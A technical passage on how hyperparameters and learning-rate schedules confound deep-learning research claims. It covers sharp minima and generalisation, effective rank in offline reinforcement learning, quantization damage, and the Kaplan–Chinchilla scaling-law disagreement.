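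A confounder can produce the same order in every run. If a property takes 1 billion tokens of training to appear and an unrelated ability takes 3 billion, the property will come first in every seed. More runs would make the order more certain without making a causal link more likely. To test for a causal link, researchers have to change the property and check whether the ability changes too, as it did when Chen and colleagues promoted syntactic attention in BERT.

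A property can also form early and return after researchers disrupt it, even though its particular form is replaceable. Oh and colleagues studied the hidden units of MLPs. Each unit has a reader, which determines what activates it, and a writer, the vector it then adds to the model's representation. In trained models, most writers point against their own readers. In a model with 29 million weights, the pairing of readers and writers differed measurably from chance by step 100 of 20,000 in every seed.

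Oh and colleagues shuffled the writers among the readers at one of four points in training and then continued training. The runs shuffled at the three earlier points ended with a loss within 0.004 nats of an undisturbed run's, although the new writers only partly resembled the original ones. The network therefore didn't need its original pairing to reach that loss. But the writers adapted to their new readers, so the experiment couldn't show whether a network would do as well with no such pairing.

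## Sharpness, feature rank and hyperparameter sweeps

Differences in hyperparameters can mislead researchers even when they compare finished networks instead of checkpoints. This happened with two internal properties, sharpness and effective rank. Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their final values, and many researchers have used it to explain why some networks do better than others on new data. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions that a network's features occupy, and it seemed to explain why some game-playing agents fail. In both cases, the link with performance depended on which hyperparameter settings the researchers compared.

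### Large batches and sharp minima

Near a minimum of the training loss, a small change ε in the weights raises the loss by about

½ εᵀHε

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Among all changes of length ρ, the worst one raises the loss by ½ρ²λ_max. Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. If the loss is 50w₁² + ½w₂², the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so λ_max is 100. Moving w₁ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving w₂ by the same amount raises it by only 0.005. A minimum with a high λ_max is sharp, and one with a low λ_max is flat.

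In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) used sharpness to explain why networks trained with large batches often do worse on new data. They trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches containing a tenth of the training data. Calculating eigenvalues would have taken too much computation, so they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss. Their sharpness measure is the increase in loss, as a percentage of one plus the loss at the final weights.

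| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
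| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Keskar and colleagues drew a causal conclusion, writing that the poorer generalisation is "due to the fact that" large-batch training tends to end in sharp minima. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and they argued that this noise pushes the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss and into wide ones. The loss on new data differs slightly in shape from the training loss. If its valleys are shifted slightly, the error barely changes in a wide valley but rises a lot in a narrow one.

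The table shows that batch size affected both sharpness and accuracy, but by very different amounts. The digit network became 167 times as sharp and lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network became less than nine times as sharp and lost 3.1 points. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ in difficulty. Keskar and colleagues also found that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) and two other methods narrowed the accuracy gap, but the minima remained relatively sharp.

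Batch size also changes the number of updates. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 195 updates with batches of 256 but 10 with batches of 5,000. Keskar and colleagues trained every network until its loss stopped improving, so unfinished training is a less obvious explanation. But *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that small-batch training also moves the weights farther from where they started, and proposes longer training as the remedy. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes later experiments that traced the gap to the number of updates and closed it completely by adjusting that number. It also describes training on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, using a learning rate proportional to the batch size. Large batches therefore need not hurt generalisation, and the number of updates may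 have affected sharpness and accuracy separately.

### Changing sharpness without changing the function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that a network's sharpness can change while its outputs stay the same. The proof concerns networks that use the ReLU, an activation function φ that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise:

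1. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so φ(αz) = αφ(z).
2. A network with one hidden layer computes y = φ(xθ₁)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are its two sets of weights. Multiplying θ₁ by α and dividing θ₂ by α leaves y unchanged for every input x, so accuracy on new data stays the same too.
3. The curvature does change. A fixed change to the second layer's weights now has α times as much effect, so the second derivatives for that layer become α² times as large. Those for the first layer shrink by the same factor.
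4. A large enough or small enough α can therefore make λ_max as high as we like.

The simplest case has one positive weight in each layer, a and b. If the input and the correct output are both 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 gives zero loss and has λ_max = a² + b². So λ_max is 2 when a = b = 1 and 100.01 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the network computes the same function in both cases.

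Defining flatness by volume doesn't solve the problem. Dinh and colleagues showed that the connected region of nearly equal loss around any such minimum has infinite volume, because the weights can move through endless rescaled versions of themselves. All minima are then equally flat. (The local learning coefficient avoids this problem, since rescaling doesn't change it.)

A high λ_max therefore can't by itself make a network generalise badly. But the proof doesn't show which minima training reaches. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, point out that ordinary training would probably never produce the rescaled networks. Sharpness could still predict generalisation among the networks that training does produce, and researchers can only test this by training many of them.

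### Testing measures across thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested how well more than 40 measures, including several versions of sharpness, predict the generalisation gap, which is the error rate on new data minus the error rate on the training data. They trained 3⁷ = 2,187 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values of seven hyperparameters: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimiser and dropout (switching off random units during training). They stopped each run when its training loss reached 0.01, because differences in training loss could otherwise have predicted the gap.

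They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is the average over all pairs of networks of

sign(μ₁ − μ₂) · sign(g₁ − g₂)

where μ is the measure and g is the gap. A pair counts as +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and as −1 if it has the smaller one.

A measure can get a high τ by tracking a single hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that identified a network's depth and otherwise guessed at random would score 0.362 in their sweep. So they also calculated τ separately for each hyperparameter, comparing only networks that had the same values for the other six, and averaged the seven results. On this average, the depth measure scores only 0.11. The table gives the results for two versions of sharpness and for a measure based on the spectral norm, which is the most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector.

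| Hyperparameter that varied | Sharpness | Sharpness relative to weight size | Spectral measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.26 |
| Learning rate | 0.72 | 0.76 | −0.67 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.82 | −0.91 |
| Width | 0.19 | 0.27 | −0.24 |
| Weight decay | 0.59 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| Dropout | −0.36 | 0.15 | −0.76 |
| Average of the seven | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.43 |
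| All pairs of networks | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.54 |

Jiang and colleagues measured sharpness by how far they could move the weights in the worst direction before training error exceeded 10%. The relative version lets larger weights move farther, which largely cancels the effect of the rescaling Dinh and colleagues described. Both versions were among the best measures overall, but ordinary sharpness failed for dropout, which usually reduced the generalisation gap while making the minima sharper. The spectral measure had the wrong sign for all seven hyperparameters, although theory suggests a lower spectral norm should mean better generalisation.

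Jiang and colleagues then tried to check whether confounding by the hyperparameters could explain each measure's correlation with the gap. For every pair of networks, they recorded which one had the higher measure (V_μ) and which had the larger gap (V_g). They then calculated

I(V_μ ; V_g | U_S) / H(V_g | U_S)

U_S stands for the values of a chosen set of hyperparameters. The numerator is the mutual information between the two comparisons given those values, and the denominator is the remaining uncertainty about which gap is larger. If a hyperparameter in the set explains the whole correlation, the ratio should be close to zero. A measure's final score is its lowest ratio over all sets of up to two hyperparameters.

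Relative sharpness scored 0.054, meaning it removed about 5% of the remaining uncertainty. Ordinary sharpness scored 0.022, and the number of weights scored zero. Even the true gap scored only 0.050 after the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so 0.054 is a respectable result. However, fixing two hyperparameters leaves five others that could confound the result. Mutual information also ignores the direction of a relationship, so the spectral measure, which is reliably wrong, still scored 0.036, more than ordinary sharpness.

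*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that researchers should judge a theory by its worst result across the settings it is supposed to cover, rather than by its average. A measure that is right about nine kinds of change and always wrong about a tenth has an average error of only 10%, but it fails to explain generalisation whenever someone makes the tenth kind of change.

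Dziugaite and colleagues compared pairs of settings that differed in one hyperparameter, such as a depth of three and a depth of four. They trained ten networks with different seeds at each setting, which gave 100 comparisons per pair. The sign error is the share of comparisons in which a measure wrongly predicts the direction of the change in generalisation. The researchers discarded differences too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 pairs of settings that differed in width.

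Each of the 24 measures tested had a sign error of 100% for at least one pair of settings. One flatness-based measure did well when depth increased from three to four but failed completely from four to five. Averaging over both datasets would have hidden that nearly all of this measure's failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly, rather than from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

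The worst case is a severe test, because even a real cause can give the wrong prediction when a stronger one changes at the same time. Suppose sharpness does some harm to generalisation, and adding a layer makes a network slightly sharper but helps it much more in another way. Sharpness would then predict that the deeper network generalises worse, when it actually generalises better. A failure of this kind rules out sharpness as the whole explanation of generalisation, but sharpness may still be one of the causes.

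### Simpson's paradox

An invented example with six networks and two learning rates shows how pooling can reverse a correlation:

| Learning rate | Sharpness | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 6% |
| High | 2 | 5% |
| High | 3 | 4% |
| Low | 7 | 10% |
| Low | 8 | 9% |
| Low | 9 | 8% |

At each learning rate, the sharper networks make fewer errors, and the correlation between sharpness and error is exactly −1. Across all six networks, it is +0.79, because the higher learning rate goes with both lower sharpness and lower error. Someone who looked only at the pooled data would wrongly conclude that sharp minima are bad. Kendall's τ also changes sign, from −1 at each learning rate to +0.2 for the pooled data.

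Splitting the data by learning rate is the right choice because the experimenter sets the learning rate before training, so it can't mediate between sharpness and error. The correlations within the groups may not be causal either, since something else must have made some networks sharper than others at the same learning rate.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a real case among about 150 image classifiers. The models came from a competition to predict generalisation, which released them in two sets, each divided into groups. Models in the same group had equal depth and differed only in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay. Martin and Mahoney studied two properties of the weight matrices, neither of which is sharpness. One was the logarithm of the spectral norm, averaged over layers. The other was a power-law exponent that describes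 how quickly the eigenvalues of each weight matrix multiplied by its transpose become rarer as they get larger. Separate theories predict that lower values of each go with better models.

In the second set of models, both correlations changed sign when models of different depths were pooled. Within groups of equal depth, more accurate models generally had higher spectral norms, contrary to theory, but across all depths they had lower ones. The exponent's correlation with accuracy agreed with theory within groups but contradicted it across all depths. The first set showed no reversal. Some trends within groups were weak, and Martin and Mahoney suspected that one group in the second set was overtrained.

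The spectral norm was more useful for comparing depths, and the exponent for comparing training settings at one depth, so neither would be a safe guide to every decision about a model. An earlier measure called AlphaHat multiplies the two for each layer, and using it removed the reversal. This makes AlphaHat a better predictor for these models, but Martin and Mahoney didn't change either property directly, so they could not show that either property affects accuracy.

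### Lowering sharpness on purpose

Researchers can also change the training settings to reduce sharpness, then check whether generalisation improves. Raising the learning rate η lowers sharpness effectively. On a one-dimensional loss ½λw², each step of gradient descent turns w into (1 − ηλ)w. If λ is greater than 2/η, then 1 − ηλ is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. A network trained on all its data at every step can't stay where the curvature is much higher than 2/η. The highest curvature, λ_max, often rises to about 2/η and stays there, which is near 200 for a learning rate of 0.01 and near 40 for 0.05.

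*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) extended this to small batches. There, the average curvature of each batch's own loss, measured in the direction of that batch's gradient, settles near 2/η. The λ_max of the full training loss stays below this level, and smaller batches push it lower. This result helps explain why Keskar and colleagues found flatter minima with small batches, but it is not a test of whether flatness improves accuracy.

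Kaur and colleagues tested this with VGG networks on CIFAR-10, training each to 99% training accuracy. With batches of 100, a higher learning rate lowered λ_max and raised test accuracy, as the flatness explanation predicts. With batches of 5,000, a higher learning rate still lowered λ_max, but test accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain point. Some small-batch networks had much higher test accuracy than large-batch networks with about the same λ_max.

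They also raised the learning rate and batch size in proportion, for example from 0.005 with batches of 100 to 0.025 with batches of 500. This lowered λ_max and left accuracy almost unchanged. Very strong dropout lowered both λ_max and accuracy. Batch normalization improved accuracy at high learning rates without consistently lowering λ_max.

None of these changes affects sharpness alone, so a high learning rate with large batches could have a harmful side effect that cancels a real benefit of flatness. But the results show that lowering λ_max is not enough to improve generalisation, even in networks that ordinary training can reach. They are also evidence that λ_max does not fully explain the benefits of small batches, since accuracy differed at equal λ_max.

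The best practical argument for flatness is the success of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

*On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Deng and Pang, 2026) compared SAM with ordinary training in three networks. SAM raised accuracy by almost 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.2 to 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. In one network, ResNet-18, it also lowered λ_max on CIFAR-100 from 291 to 167.

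Deng and Pang also trained 900 networks with two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 values of ρ. In all 50 combinations of the other settings, λ_max tended to fall as ρ increased, and the correlation was significant in 49. Because the experimenters chose ρ, this is good evidence that SAM lowers sharpness, but it is weaker evidence that lower sharpness improves accuracy. Accuracy sometimes fell at very large ρ even though λ_max generally kept decreasing. Kaur and colleagues found that with batches of 5,000, SAM lowered λ_max but did not improve accuracy.

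Another of Deng and Pang's results points against the flatness explanation. For stable minima under SAM, they derived the upper limit

λ_max ≤ (bΓ / 2ρη²)^(1/3)

where b is the batch size and Γ is a limit on the size of the gradient. If flatness helps, settings with a low limit should tend to give accurate networks. When Deng and Pang pooled all their settings, the rank correlation between the part of the limit that depends on the settings and test accuracy was +0.91 for both architectures. Settings that allowed sharper minima therefore gave better accuracy. The paper presents this as a strong association and doesn't discuss its direction. The positive sign may come from very large values of ρ and η that disrupt training, and the calculation used the theoretical limit, not measured sharpness. But it doesn't support the view that flatter is better.

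Deng and Pang cite work by Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showing that lower sharpness can't be the only source of SAM's benefits. Jiang and colleagues had already given two reasons why adding a complexity measure to the loss can mislead as a test of whether the measure matters. The extra term may make training harder in general. Ordinary training may also already favour low values of the measure, in which case penalising it further would achieve little even if it mattered.

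Regularizing against flatness avoids the second problem. Experimenters add a term that favours sharp minima, keep the learning rate and batch size fixed, and train all networks to the same training loss. If the sharper networks generalise equally well, flatness isn't necessary for generalisation. If they do worse, experimenters still need a control with an equally disruptive penalty to rule out general damage to training, as in the BERT experiments. The sharpness measure also has to be insensitive to rescaling. Otherwise, training could increase measured sharpness by multiplying one layer's weights and dividing another's, without changing what the network computes.

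Kaur and colleagues measured sharpness by λ_max, but sharpness relative to weight size did better in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues and is much less vulnerable to rescaling. So it is still plausible that a relative form of flatness contributes to generalisation in small-batch training. The original claim, that large-batch networks generalise poorly because their minima are sharp, no longer has good support.

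### Effective rank in game-playing agents

Effective rank had a similar history in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains only on a fixed record of games played by other agents. A deep Q-network (DQN) does this by learning to predict the total future reward of each possible action.

The effective rank describes the features in the network's last hidden layer. Researchers feed the network N inputs and record the activations of the layer's D units in a matrix with N rows and D columns. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ... ≥ σ_D, measure how much of the features lies along each independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

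(σ₁ + ... + σₖ) / (σ₁ + ... + σ_D) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ usually set to 0.01. If a layer has the singular values 90, 9.5 and 0.5, its effective rank is 2, because the first two make up 99.5% of the total.

Kumar and colleagues (2020) found that the effective rank can collapse during offline training, and that performance fell with it in a significant share of Atari games. A network with few independent features may be unable to tell different situations apart, so a causal link seemed plausible. In image classification, however, other researchers argued that low rank improves performance.

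In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested the link on a larger scale. In a narrow sweep of one algorithm on Atari, with a batch size of 32 and a few learning rates, agents with a higher effective rank tended to perform better. When they added other models and a wider range of hyperparameters, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. It also disappeared in a broad sweep on DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments. Some agents with a collapsed rank played as well as the best ones from the narrow sweep, and some with a high rank played badly.

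The activation function explains much of the difference. A ReLU unit is "dead" if it outputs zero for every input, and a high learning rate can kill many units. If d of the D units are dead, the effective rank can't exceed D − d. Dead units also reduce the network's capacity to learn, so they can lower both rank and performance, which would make them a confounder. The tanh function, which is smooth and does not go flat at zero, largely avoids the problem. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the effective rank by about 67 on average, but did not necessarily improve performance.

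In 256 configurations on two Atari games, rank and performance correlated strongly among ReLU networks but not among tanh networks. On Gravitar, ReLU agents with above-median rank outscored the others by 1.15 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.19 for tanh agents. Gulcehre and colleagues call these differences treatment effects, but they sorted the agents by rank after training instead of assigning ranks at random. They acknowledge that confounders could explain the differences.

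The correlation exists under some conditions and not others, which statisticians call an interaction. It is not a case of Simpson's paradox, because when Gulcehre and colleagues divided their agents into subgroups, they found no consistent trend that pooling had hidden. A researcher who swept only ReLU networks could measure the correlation correctly and still infer a rule that fails for other networks.

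The same rank can also mean different things at different points in training. In ReLU agents, the rank typically fell within a few updates while the network learned simple behaviour, then rose as it learned more complex behaviour. With long enough training, it often collapsed again as units died. After a fixed number of steps, agents with very low learning rates had a low rank because they had learned little, while agents with very high learning rates had a low rank because their units were dead. Raising the learning rate could therefore raise or lower the rank, depending on where the agent was in this sequence.

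Attempts to prevent the collapse did not restore performance. Gulcehre and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that trains the network to recognise altered versions of the same image. With a large weight, this loss kept the rank high but made the agents play worse. The added task competes with learning to play, so the result doesn't prove that higher rank is useless. Similarly, agents trained to imitate the recorded actions had a much higher rank than DQN agents but lower scores.

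An extreme collapse in feature rank probably limits an agent. Gulcehre and colleagues found consistently poor performance only when the rank was severely low, and no reliable benefit from more rank above that level. At a rank of 1, their small test networks had no active ReLU units left.

Effective rank could still be useful for prediction, since developers often need to choose between offline agents without letting them play. Gulcehre and colleagues used it to choose among 12 learning rates for ReLU agents and measured the regret, which is how far the chosen agent fell short of the best one. After 2 million training steps, choosing the highest rank gave an average regret of 0.24, while choosing the fewest dead units gave 0.45. After 20 million steps, dead units did better, with a regret of 0.25 compared with 0.40 for rank. A developer would therefore need to know which measure works at a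 given training length, and finding that out requires letting some agents play.

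## Learning-rate schedules, quantization damage and scaling laws

Most learning-rate schedules stretch or shrink to fit the length of the training run, so language models trained on different amounts of text usually have different schedules too. An effect of the schedule can then look like an effect of the data. This happened in research on quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. In 2024, two groups concluded that training on more text makes models lose more performance when quantized, but a third group later traced most of the loss to the schedule.

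### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

Most runs begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate climbs to its peak. Under cosine decay, it then follows half a cosine wave down to a low final value. If that value is zero and we ignore the warmup, the learning rate after t tokens is

η(t) = ½ η_max (1 + cos(πt / T))

where T is the planned length of the run. After 10 billion tokens, a run planned for 10 billion has a learning rate of zero, while a run planned for 100 billion is still at 98% of its peak. The two models have read the same amount of text but are in very different states.

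A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds the learning rate constant after the warmup and lowers it only in a final phase. Training during the constant phase doesn't depend on when the run will end, so researchers can take a checkpoint from this phase, decay the learning rate, and get a finished model for that amount of data without restarting training.

Decaying the learning rate improves a model considerably. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) compared cosine schedules of different lengths. At any given step, the best model was the one whose schedule ended there. A checkpoint from the middle of a longer cosine run therefore underestimates what a model could achieve with that much data.

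### More tokens and more damage

Developers usually store each weight of a trained model in 16 bits. With b bits, a weight can take only 2ᵇ values, which is 16 values at four bits and 8 at three. The simplest method rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a spacing s:

ŵ = s · round(w / s), where s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the spacing at four bits is 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. At three bits the spacing is 0.23, and the weight becomes 0.23. The quantized model needs less memory and often runs faster, but its loss usually rises, and this rise is called quantization damage. All three groups mainly used GPTQ, a more careful method designed to keep each layer's outputs close to their original values.

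Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. (This is a different Kumar from the one who studied effective rank.) They fitted the damage δ with the formula

δ = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P/γ)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits, and C and γ are constants. According to this formula, doubling the data increases the damage by about 42%, and doubling the model's size reduces it by about 21%. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.97, and two other quantization methods gave the same pattern. At low precision, extra training data could even make the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggested that more data leads a model to pack more information into its weights, so that rounding them does more harm.

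Ouyang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*. They quantized 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, which had 160 million to 12 billion weights, and found that damage grew in proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.53. From this they forecast severe damage at two and three bits for models trained on 100 trillion tokens, almost 500 times the number used to train their last checkpoint.

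These checkpoints came from single runs with cosine decay. By the last checkpoint in the study, at step 98,000 of 143,000, the learning rate had fallen by more than half. Ouyang and colleagues noted that weights change less between late checkpoints than between early ones, and argued that a model stops tolerating changes larger than those it has recently undergone. But the learning rate scales every update, so its decay would shrink the changes even if the amount of data had no effect.

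### Separating data from schedule

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) first examines public models with up to 32 billion weights. The most informative was SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens. Quantization damage rose early in training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. If the amount of training data were the main cause, the damage should have kept growing while the learning rate was constant.

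The evidence from OLMo 2, another model family, is less clear. Quantization damage rose slowly during a long cosine decay and steeply during a short linear decay at the end, but the developers also switched to higher-quality data for the last phase, so the data and the learning rate changed together.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own models. They ran a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate and started separate decays after 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens, as well as at the end of a run of 100 billion. The finished models had similar quantization damage, although the one trained on the most data had seen about eight times as much as the one trained on the least. Damage did rise slightly during the constant phase.

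They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' comparison with both schedules at two model sizes, 70 million and 160 million weights. Under cosine decay, quantization damage grew with the number of training tokens, as before. Under WSD, it grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. Worse training under WSD doesn't explain the difference, because a WSD model could reach a lower loss before quantization than its cosine counterpart.

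This is good evidence that more data does not by itself make a model of this kind harder to quantize. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect of data, since some growth remained at 70 million weights. The controlled experiments used small models, and the evidence from large ones is observational.

The 2024 formula could still be useful for prediction. A developer who trains with cosine decay and lengthens the run should expect more quantization damage, whatever the cause. But the formula doesn't show that the developer has to choose between more data and a model that is easy to quantize. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that a higher peak learning rate reduced the damage at a similar loss before quantization. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from the constant phase also helped. At three bits, the averaged model had a lower loss than the models with a decayed learning rate, although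 it was worse at full precision.

### Why the linear-decay check was not enough

Kumar and colleagues had considered whether their result came from the schedule. They replaced cosine decay with linear decay in their 30-million-weight model, and damage still grew with the number of tokens, so the trend didn't depend on the shape of the cosine curve.

It couldn't separate the effect of the schedule from that of the data, because both schedules spread the decay over the whole run. In both, the learning rate is a function of t/T, the fraction of the run completed, so the number of tokens processed at a low learning rate is proportional to the total. The table shows how many tokens a model would process at less than a tenth of the peak rate under each schedule, if the rate falls to zero and we ignore the warmup.

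| Schedule | Run of 1.5 billion tokens | Run of 26 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 0.31 billion | 5.3 billion |
| Linear decay | 0.15 billion | 2.6 billion |
| WSD, linear decay over the last 10% | 0.015 billion | 0.26 billion |
| WSD, linear decay over the last 1 billion tokens | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |

Switching from cosine to linear decay halves the amount of training at a low learning rate, but the longer run still gets 17 times as much of it as the shorter one. Only a final decay of fixed length makes the amount of low-rate training independent of the run's length. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues describe their final decay inconsistently, as 1,900 steps and as 10% of the run, which would be 19,000 steps in their longest run. If the decay took a fixed share of each run, longer runs still had more training at a low rate, which might explain the remaining growth at 70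 million weights.

A full test would vary the two factors independently, pairing each of several amounts of training data with several lengths of final decay. If damage depended only on the decay, it would be the same for every amount of data at a given decay length.

### Curvature and sensitivity to fine-tuning

Curvature may explain how a falling learning rate makes a model more fragile. If the rounding errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ², the expected rise in loss near a minimum is

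½ σ² tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of its eigenvalues. Quantization damage should therefore depend on the curvature in all directions, not just on λ_max. In the 160-million-weight model, the trace stayed level at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly during the decay, much as the damage did. Higher peak learning rates led to larger rounding errors but a smaller trace, and the damage was lower overall.

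This makes curvature a plausible mediator between learning rate and damage, but Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did not change curvature while holding the schedule fixed. They did run such a test on the size of the gradient, which also rises late in training. When they used AdamC, a modified optimiser, to reduce the gradient's surge at the end of the run, the damage was almost identical. The surge therefore seems to be a by-product of the learning-rate decay, although it coincided with the damage.

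Researchers have made a similar claim about fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that as models train on more tokens, they become more sensitive to fine-tuning and to random noise in their weights. With enough training, this sensitivity can outweigh the benefit of the extra data. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the increased sensitivity to learning-rate decay. In two models with WSD schedules, sharpness stayed flat until the decay began and then rose dramatically. At that point, fine-tuning also started to erase much more of SmolLM3's earlier abilities. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that they "technically cannot claim causality".

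In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) intervened on learning-rate decay by training models of 1 and 8 billion weights both with and without it. The models without decay consistently performed better after fine-tuning, even where the models with decay had performed better before it. They also ended in flatter minima. This is evidence that decay causally affects how well a model adapts, though it does not rule out an effect of the amount of data.

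### The disputed cause of a scaling-law disagreement

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a learning-rate schedule had supposedly misled researchers about scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and training compute. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed compute budget C forces a choice between a larger model and more data. Researchers usually describe the best model size as proportional to Cᵃ.

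*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimated the exponent *a* at 0.88, or 0.73 after adjusting for batch size. With the adjusted figure, a tenfold increase in compute should go to a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) found a value of about 0.5, so model size and data should both grow about 3.2-fold. The paper tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which has 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same compute.

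Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement largely to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, with 3,000 steps of warmup and a cosine decay that reached zero after about 130 billion tokens. They estimated the results of shorter training from losses partway through these runs. Those losses were too high, because a run planned to end at that point would already have decayed its learning rate. Training on less data therefore looked less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this had contributed to the higher exponent.

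This explanation was plausible, and their experiments confirmed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but they didn't show that correcting the decay would change the exponent. Chinchilla's success supported their recommendation for dividing compute, but not their explanation for why the earlier recommendation was different.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first approximated the original setup, using models with 5 to 901 million weights, and then corrected one feature at a time. The table gives the exponent a after each step on two datasets.

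| Setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation of the 2020 setup | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the output layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warmup for smaller models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the cosine decay to the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Kaplan and colleagues left the output layer out of their compute estimates. This barely matters for large models, but it omitted roughly 90% of the compute for the smallest ones. They also used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size, so small models reached their optimal amount of training before the warmup ended. The final correction adjusted the learning rate, the batch size and an optimiser setting called β₂.

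Matching the decay to the length of each run lowered the exponent by only about 0.03. The final setup had no decay and still agreed closely with Hoffmann and colleagues, so careful decay is not necessary for their result. The contribution of each correction might depend on the order in which Porian and colleagues made them, but that wouldn't affect the conclusion from the final setup.

Decay lowered the loss substantially, especially at larger compute budgets, but it had little effect on the exponent because the exponent depends on which model size is best at each budget. If three sizes have losses of 3.4, 3.2 and 3.3 at the same budget and decay lowers each by 0.1, the middle size is still the best. A factor can therefore have a large effect on the outcome without distorting the comparison researchers want to make.

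Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right if "learning-rate schedule" includes the warmup, which accounted for about 0.10 of the difference. Porian and colleagues argue that Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation was mainly about decay, because their experiment varied only that. The runs by Porian and colleagues were also much smaller than those behind Chinchilla. They could reproduce the 2020 setup only approximately, because the raw data are not public, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes.

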